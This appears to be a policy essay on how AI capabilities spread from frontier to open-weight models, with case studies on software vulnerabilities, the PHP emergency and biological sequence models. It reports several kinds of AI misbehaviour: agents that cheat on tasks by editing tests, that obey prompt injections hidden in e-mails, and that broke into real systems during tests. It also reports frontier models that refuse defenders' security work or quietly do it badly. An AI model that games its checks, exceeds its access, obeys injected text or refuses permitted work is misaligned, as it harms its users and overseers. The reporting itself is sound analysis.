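Algorithmic progress is one way weaker systems can become stronger, because it lowers the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Developers of weaker models can learn new methods by reading papers or hiring people from leading companies, or they can reconstruct a method once they know it works. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, several other companies produced their own within months.

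Another route is distillation, which in the industry's loose sense means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes smaller models that developers trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

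Epoch guesses from this and similar cases that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill, which is worrying because a criminal who wants a model for breaking into banks does not need broad ability.

The final route is to download a finished model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so publishing the weights removes most of the cost. The largest open-weight models are still too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, more than the memory of 16 H100s. But Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

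Running an open-weight model can also be very cheap. AISI estimates that one full-length attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Claude.

### How long a hundredfold gap lasts

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training today, the threshold in California's law, and a developer may use only 10^24 FLOP without inspection. The developer needs methods that are 100 times as efficient. If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year, the wait is

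years = log(100) ÷ log(*r*)

At 3 times a year, this gives 4.2 years, and at 60 times a year, a little over 13 months. The table covers other rates and gap sizes.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap | Thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months | 2.5 years |
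| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

At a given rate, making the gap ten times larger adds a fixed amount of time to the wait. At 60 times a year, a regulator who lowered the exempt limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would gain less than seven months. If the law instead exempts developers based on how much they spend, cheaper chips also shorten the wait. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, a hundredfold gap in spending would close in about 3.2 years even at the slowest rate in the table.

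### Why the estimated rates differ so much

The rate of 3 a year comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first and most general stage of training.

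The rate of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff drafted the treaty with the 10^24 cap. For each of several levels of ability, it takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and fits a line to estimate how fast the compute required fell. A weighted average of the lines gives a roughly 60-fold fall per year, but the median gives only a 16-fold fall.

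The estimates partly measure different things. MIRI's includes gains from later training, such as training models to reason, which contributed a lot after 2023. It also measures how quickly developers match an ability somebody has already demonstrated. They can use distillation for this, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy.

The higher figure is also much less certain. Epoch AI's review of the evidence notes that such trend lines often rest on a handful of models and sometimes give absurd results, such as 30,000 times a year. If newer models are trained specifically for the benchmarks, progress will look faster than it is. Two other sources differ almost as widely. *Efficiency vs Capability* estimates that better algorithms cut open-weight prices by a factor of about 3.2 a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives rates from 2 to 400 times a year,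 with a median of about 10. Epoch's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. MIRI's forecast for the following year was 20, with a range from 2 to 200.

The catch-up rate is the more relevant one for a developer trying to match a known capability, though estimates of it are noisy. At Epoch's best guess, the hundredfold gap would last about two years.

However, small developers may benefit less than this suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with an older architecture at different scales. According to Epoch's review, the transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, and the researchers projected that it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10^23. If most progress grows with scale in this way, a developer limited to small training runs gets only part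 of the gain. But the projection goes far beyond the largest experiments, and a small developer could still distil or download a model that somebody else trained at full scale.

### Old capabilities spread while leaders gain new ones

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can afford it. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model, so the biggest spenders' models improve too.

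Suppose a leading company starts with 10^26 FLOP of training compute and a small developer with 10^24. Better methods triple what both can get from the same compute each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about 5 times a year, so the leading company's compute grows fivefold each year while the small developer's stays the same.

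After 4.2 years, the small developer can train a model as capable as the leader's first one. By then, the leader's training run is worth about 85,000 times as much as the small developer's, up from 100 times at the start. The small developer may therefore have become dangerous even though it has fallen much further behind the leader. The leader's advantage helps only if people can use it for protection.

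Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", since these developers will probably discover dangerous capabilities first. This supports regulating the largest developers first, as the state laws do. But those laws will eventually not be enough on their own, because the developers they exempt later gain access to the same capabilities.

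The simple model leaves out the possibility that leaders keep their best methods secret, which would slow the access effect. It also leaves out that some tasks have a ceiling, beyond which a better model adds little. If a weaker model can already write a perfectly convincing fraudulent e-mail, an attacker gains nothing by using the leader's stronger model for that task.

### Time to prepare

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first clear warning of a capability and its wide availability. Society can use this time to repair weak systems, train staff and plan for emergencies. Toner considers this more realistic than trying to keep a dangerous capability from terrorists forever, which would require increasingly intrusive controls as the capability became cheaper.

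The buffer is long enough if

warning before the frontier gains the capability + open-weight lag ≥ time needed to prepare

Suppose hospitals need 18 months to replace software that AI could help criminals attack. If open-weight models trail the frontier by six months, hospitals would need a warning a year before any frontier model could carry out the attack. A warning that came only when a company tested its finished model would be a year late. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an argument that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

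To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that researchers get better at forecasting particular dangerous capabilities and that developers delay the open release of models that have them. A delay of a few months would be much easier to enforce than a permanent ban. But The Next Web reports that, as of August 2026, the White House's voluntary system for reviewing frontier models did not appear to cover open-weight ones.

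Companies could also slow distillation by keeping their strongest models to themselves or sharing them only with a few trusted customers. Others could then no longer train copies on the models' answers, but most of the people who need to defend themselves would lose access too. To avoid this, companies would have to extend trusted access to hospitals as well as security firms.

Shortening the preparation may be the most dependable way to meet the condition. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues for heavy investment in resilience because resilience spreads defences across society, whereas controls on access depend on a single point that can fail. Hospitals that already have backups and a tested way to install updates need less warning of any particular attack.

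Toner does not promise that the buffer will be enough. Several threats could arrive at once, or someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The argument concerns people who misuse AI, and Toner is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that are more capable than people and act against them.

### Weak systems that can lead to dangerous ones

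Barnett would also restrict weaker systems that could help develop a catastrophically dangerous model or be modified into one. A law based only on a model's current capabilities would not cover either kind.

Producing a dangerous successor takes chips as well as a model that is good at AI research. Most of an AI company's computing power goes to experiments, according to Epoch, and someone with a downloaded model and one computer can't run many. A leading company has plenty of chips but would use its own strongest model. The more likely case is a mid-sized developer with a few thousand chips, an open-weight model that is good at research, and revenue or training runs too small for the state laws to cover. If open-weight models lag by six months in research as they do in hacking, that developer could have something close to today's best research models by mid-2027. Barnett also thinks developers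 might be tempted to build such models because the danger is less obvious than with a model that can itself attack people.

AISI notes that anyone with a model's weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Its testers did not need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but carried it out when they asked again. People can also add tools or train a model further, using methods developed after its release. An auditor of an open-weight model would therefore need to test modified versions as well as the original, and repeat the tests as methods improve.

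Taken literally, Barnett's standard would cover almost any general model, since enough extra training could make almost any of them dangerous. A workable rule would need to limit how much modification counts. For instance, a regulator could ask whether a skilled team could make the model dangerous with less than 10^23 FLOP, the treaty's cap on further training. If the team would need almost as much compute as it takes to train a new model, restricting the existing one would achieve little.

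### Whether cheaper models behave worse

Even an unmodified model may do harm by cheating on its tasks or following a criminal's instructions. In early December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how models behave as agents. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without properly doing the task. For example, an agent asked to fix a program might change the tests so the broken program passes.

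Another test measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. A household assistant might open an e-mail that tells it to forward the family's bank statements, and do so. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* report these results:

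| Model | Weights | Reward hacking | Successful prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% each | Only slightly above Google's best |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% | Not reported |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% | Not reported |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | Not reported | 2.3% |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Not reported | 64.7% |
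| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Open | Not reported | 94.3% |

Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for reward hacking. But the two highest reported rates were for closed models, and only one of these, Gemini 3.8 Flash, comes from a line its developer sells as fast and cheap. The two open-weight models in the table did very badly on prompt injection, which is a reason to worry about weaker systems even when their owners are honest, since a stranger could take control of the agent.

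The comparison cannot show that low cost causes bad behaviour, because the models also differ in developer, age and training. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 differ in capability but had the same rate of reward hacking, which suggests that a developer's training choices may matter more than a model's strength. A fairer test would compare large and small models that one company trained in the same way.

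The rates do not measure harm either. A weak agent that cheats in half its tasks may only produce bad work, while a very capable one that rarely cheats could break into a company to get an answer, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent with a thousand opportunities to cheat each day would do so about eight times. Gray Swan says the target should be very close to zero. The reward-hacking test also has only 25 scenarios, and a stronger model may be better at recognising that it is being tested.

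Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes, though it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia. Its co-founder Zico Kolter says that businesses running an open-weight model on their own computers need to know it will behave reasonably by default. The tracker helps them judge this, but it gives much less protection against criminals, who can download the best-behaved open-weight model on the list and retrain it to obey them.

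## Software flaws and biological models: whether stronger systems can protect against weaker ones

The frontier-sufficiency argument relies on stronger AI systems to protect banks, hospitals and software companies from criminals with retrained open-weight models. Software security in 2026 was a test of this, because some defenders got the best hacking models before the public did. Biology is a harder case, since a fairly small specialised model can matter and much of the protection is physical.

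### From finding a flaw to closing it

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner never meant to allow. Attackers and defenders look for the same mistakes. Suppose the household assistant's front-door camera has one that would let a stranger watch the street. If defenders have the stronger model, protection should work as follows:

1. The model reads the camera's code and reports a possible flaw.
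2. A person checks whether the flaw is real and how serious it is (triage).
3. The maintainers, who look after the code, write a fix and test it.
4. They publish the fix.
5. The household installs it.

By the time a weaker model can find the flaw, the camera no longer has it. The maintainers write the fix once, and every camera of that type can download it.

But a published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and see where the mistake was. Exploiting a flaw that somebody has already located is usually easier than discovering one, so a weaker model may be able to do it after step 4. A household that never gets to step 5 may be worse off than if nobody had looked for the flaw.

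### More flaws on record

Security researchers list publicly known vulnerabilities in a shared catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) counts 48,244 CVEs for 2025. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported on 18 November that the 2026 total was already more than twice as high. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

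The number of fixes Microsoft published rose just as steeply. It published nearly 1,000 in September, a record according to The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026), and more than 1,400 in October. Krebs on Security reports that the October total is higher than that of any earlier full year.

Most of these flaws existed long before anyone listed them, so a longer list does not by itself mean more danger. Attackers use only a few of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws was about the same, and Clubic put it near 1.4% in November.

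If attackers exploit a steady 1.4% of flaws, the number they exploit still grows with the total, from about 675 of 48,244 to 1,400 of 100,000. Google's researchers count far fewer cases than VulnCheck but also saw an increase. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that their monthly average rose from 10.5 exploited flaws in 2025 to 18 so far in 2026. The researchers think most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, and that AI tools may have helped attackers study the fixes.

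Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication stayed level, at roughly 200 for the half-year. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that frontier models had so far been more likely to help defenders than attackers. All these figures exclude attacks that nobody noticed.

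### What became of Anthropic's findings

In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic kept the model from the public but gave it to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) explains that this project, called Glasswing, was meant to help the partners secure critical software before anyone could use AI systems to attack it.

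Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws within about a month, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

Mozilla employs engineers to write fixes, and Firefox normally updates itself. Many other open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic has searched such programs with its own models, and Anthropic (2026) gives the results up to 2 November:

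| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |
| Fixed on users' computers | Unknown |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported flaws to maintainers without review. Some of these maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Many confirmed flaws had still not been reported because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity.

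Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the reported flaws, or 629 by Anthropic's count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) compares that figure with 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had merely reported. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the counts differ because VulnCheck included only entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic included every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report.

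Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone. VulnCheck's comparison over time is still worrying. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

Some of the reports waste maintainers' time. Anthropic says 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but the outside firms had reviewed only about 17% of the total, and the 94.2% includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 34 reports from Anthropic. They judged that 19 described no vulnerability and six described a minor one, and they had yet to assess the other nine.

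According to Techzine, a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. The 5,087 reports cover 680 projects, an average of about seven and a half per project. If every report described a serious flaw and one person per project fixed them one at a time, the average project would need about 15 weeks.

AI could speed up fixing flaws too. Techzine reports that customers of Claude Security, a product Anthropic sells to businesses, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A business can change its own code without waiting for a volunteer to agree. But in open-source software, AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them.

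### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), a Japanese-language account based on statements by the PHP Foundation, traces the emergency to 2024. A foundation developer noticed signs of a fault that year, but nobody had shown how an attacker could use it. The proposed fixes might have broken existing programs, and the developers could not agree on one.

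On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported that an attacker could use the fault to take control of a web server. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) describes how Calif's researchers used an AI model, with a person deciding where to look. OpenAI independently identified the same cause on the same day. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers at the security company Wiz, who said that frontier models had made it much easier to exploit a decades-old fault.

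The fix took another ten weeks. The foundation had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). It planned to publish the fix on 22 October but moved the date forward by a day after details leaked. A company with early access then accidentally released its own repaired version too soon, so attackers could study the fix before most people could install it.

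Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline any system they could not fix immediately. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution. Many owners struggled to install the fix. Customers who shared a server had to wait for the company that ran it to install the fix, and nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the developers no longer supported. The developers published emergency fixes for some of these versions, but many owners would have needed technical help to use them.

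Three weeks later, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a few confirmed break-ins. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers seized control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Firewalls are devices that filter the traffic entering a network. Most owners probably didn't know that these firewalls' control pages ran on PHP.

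Hacktron also cites Wiz data showing that the number of vulnerable machines on the internet fell by about 67% in the first week. At that pace, 11% of them would have remained vulnerable after two weeks and about 1% after four. The real decline was probably slower, because careful owners update first and some of the remaining machines have no one looking after them. Nearly half of the affected organisations were still vulnerable after the first week.

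### Did the frontier's lead prevent a disaster?

An attacker has to adapt the PHP attack to each server, which takes a lot of skill. Hacktron, a company that sells AI security testing, suspected that there had been few break-ins because criminals mostly have access to open-weight models that aren't good enough to do this. For *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* (2026), Hacktron gave five models a working attack and asked them to adapt it to a different server in an isolated test. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The other three, all open-weight models, had failed after more than 18 hours.

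This is some of the best evidence for the frontier-sufficiency argument, because the weaker models failed at a task that mattered just when defenders needed time. But it comes from one company's test on one server, and a determined gang could give an open-weight model more help than Hacktron did. Hacktron itself suggests that the number of break-ins is also low because stolen data is hard to sell and hackers risk prison.

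The lead is also smaller for ordinary flaws. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini of Hacktron had eight models search a small web application for 15 flaws that its maintainers had since fixed. The open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, but the researchers call the gap narrow and closing fast.

### Small models that matter in biology

In hacking, the most dangerous models have also been among the strongest general ones, but this isn't necessarily true in biology. Some models learn from sequences of DNA or proteins instead of human text. Such a model can't hold a conversation, but it may predict how a mutation changes a protein or propose a sequence that no known organism has. Scientists use these models to study disease and develop medicines, and governments fear that similar abilities could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

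An American executive order of October 2023 accounted for this by setting a lower reporting threshold for biological models. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order required only reports and did not ban either kind of model. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 covers only general-purpose models and has no lower threshold for biology.

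Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute in California released in February 2025 with Nvidia and several universities, falls between the two thresholds. It has 40 billion parameters and learnt from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Two well-known protein models are useful for comparison:

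| Model | Main purpose | Approximate training compute | Above 10^23? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicting the shapes of proteins | 3 × 10^21 | No | No |
| ESM3 | Designing proteins | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Evo 2 | Predicting and designing DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | No |

AlphaFold 2, which earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was trained with about a thirtieth of the compute that would have required a report. It is not known to be dangerous, but it shows how much a small specialised model can achieve. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover many harmless academic projects. Evo 2 exceeds the 10^24 cap in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so a model of its size would need one of the treaty's exemptions.

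### What Evo 2's developers left out

The developers excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. This was in effect a self-imposed design restriction. It is easier to check than a ban on long-term planning, because an inspector with access to the training data could search it for those genomes.

The exclusion worked on the model as released. In the developers' tests, Evo 2's predictions about mutations in viruses that infect people were close to random. But Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can train it further. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black and colleagues, 2025) found that further training on the missing kind of data restored part of the lost ability in a smaller version. The study measured predictions on a computer, which is far from making a virus. Still, the result suggests that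 a developer can't rely on withholding data once the weights are public.

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of about 300 designs worked in laboratory tests. Such viruses might treat infections that antibiotics can't cure. The project needed expert biologists and a well-equipped laboratory, which a person with only a downloaded model would not have.

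Few other developers have taken even Evo 2's precaution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. In a 2026 *Science* article, researchers proposed controlling access to the small share of new biological data that would be most useful for causing harm. These controls would restrict every developer before training begins, but they could not recall data that is already public.

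An audit of every frontier language model would therefore miss some of the biological models that worry governments. It would still do some good, because a novice would probably need a general model's help to use a specialised one.

### Vaccines take longer than patches

A stronger AI system could help defenders design a vaccine, but trials and manufacturing took most of the time in the last pandemic. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it on 18 December. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

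The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to have a vaccine ready for use within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Even that may be slow, because if infections doubled every week and nothing slowed them down, ten infections would become about 200,000 in 100 days.

Countries can prepare by building stockpiles. The United States, for example, keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, but that would not help against a different virus. Masks and air filters work against many airborne diseases, but factories have to make them first.

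Screening DNA orders is closer to fixing software. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software often missed them. The researchers, led by a team at Microsoft, told the software's makers about the flaw before publishing. Improved versions then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

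The makers could copy this fix as easily as a fix for a browser. But it helps only at suppliers that screen orders, and most countries do not require screening. Someone refused by one supplier can try another, so governments would need nearly all suppliers to screen.

### When a lead becomes protection

A lead in capability protects people only if defenders can use the stronger model. Glasswing's partners could, and the researcher who found the PHP flaw used GPT-5.6 Sol through an OpenAI programme for vetted experts. But Pedhapati and colleagues complain that safeguards against misuse sometimes make frontier models refuse security work or do it badly without warning, which is one reason they test open-weight models. If a developer's safeguards block defenders while criminals can use an unrestricted open-weight model, the defenders may have the weaker tool.

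Defenders also have to trust the model. Claude models and others have broken into real systems during tests, so a hospital that lets one search its network needs to limit what the model can reach.

The next condition is that defenders install the protection before weaker models catch up. The PHP fix took ten weeks to write and some weeks to spread. That is less than the four to seven months by which open-weight models usually trail the frontier. Moderna's eleven months would have been too long, and even 100 days leaves little time to vaccinate billions of people. In biology, a lead also helps only if the frontier model is better at the relevant task. A general model that is years ahead of Evo 2 at programming may be no better at predicting the effects of a mutation.

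Hacktron's two successful runs cost about $100 and $131. At $100 per server, adapting the attack to a million servers would cost $100 million, whereas their owners could all install the same free fix. Installing it would take each owner some time, but usually much less than the attacker would need. The attacker's expense protects a small shop more than a ministry, because an attacker who wants the ministry's secrets will readily pay $131.

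Boaz Barak's *k*, the amount of defence needed to stop one unit of attack, is probably lower for well-maintained software than for disease, where a single outbreak could force governments to vaccinate billions of people. Early detection could reduce that burden, but only where clinics and laboratories are already looking for new infections.

### Whether the lead is long enough

One view is that access to powerful AI makes computer security much easier. Defenders can search all of their own code for mistakes before anyone else runs it, while attackers often can't see all of it. A program contains a finite number of mistakes, and a good fix removes one permanently. AI can also rewrite old code in safer programming languages, or help prove mathematically that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw. On this view, the 2026 flood of software flaws is mostly a backlog from decades of careless programming,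 and it should shrink as defenders work through it.

Mozilla's experience supports this view, as does the PHP flaw, which defenders reported two months before anyone recorded an attack using it. If the view is right, repeated searches of the same program with equally good models should find fewer serious flaws each time. But developers are also using AI to write far more code, which will contain new mistakes.

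The usual reply is that the stronger models' lead may be too short. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind at hacking, one of them may be able to adapt the PHP attack by about the middle of 2027. Anyone who downloaded that model could then attack any server still running an unpatched version. A longer lead would not help servers that are never patched, and the computer forensics expert Hal Pomeranz, quoted by Help Net Security, expects a "long tail" of such PHP installations.

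Both sides may be right about different computers. Browsers and large cloud services could become much safer while old websites and cheap devices become easier to attack. Money for maintainers and automatic updates would probably help the second group more than a stronger model would. From December 2027, the main rules of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act are due to require manufacturers to supply security updates for connected products, including front-door cameras.
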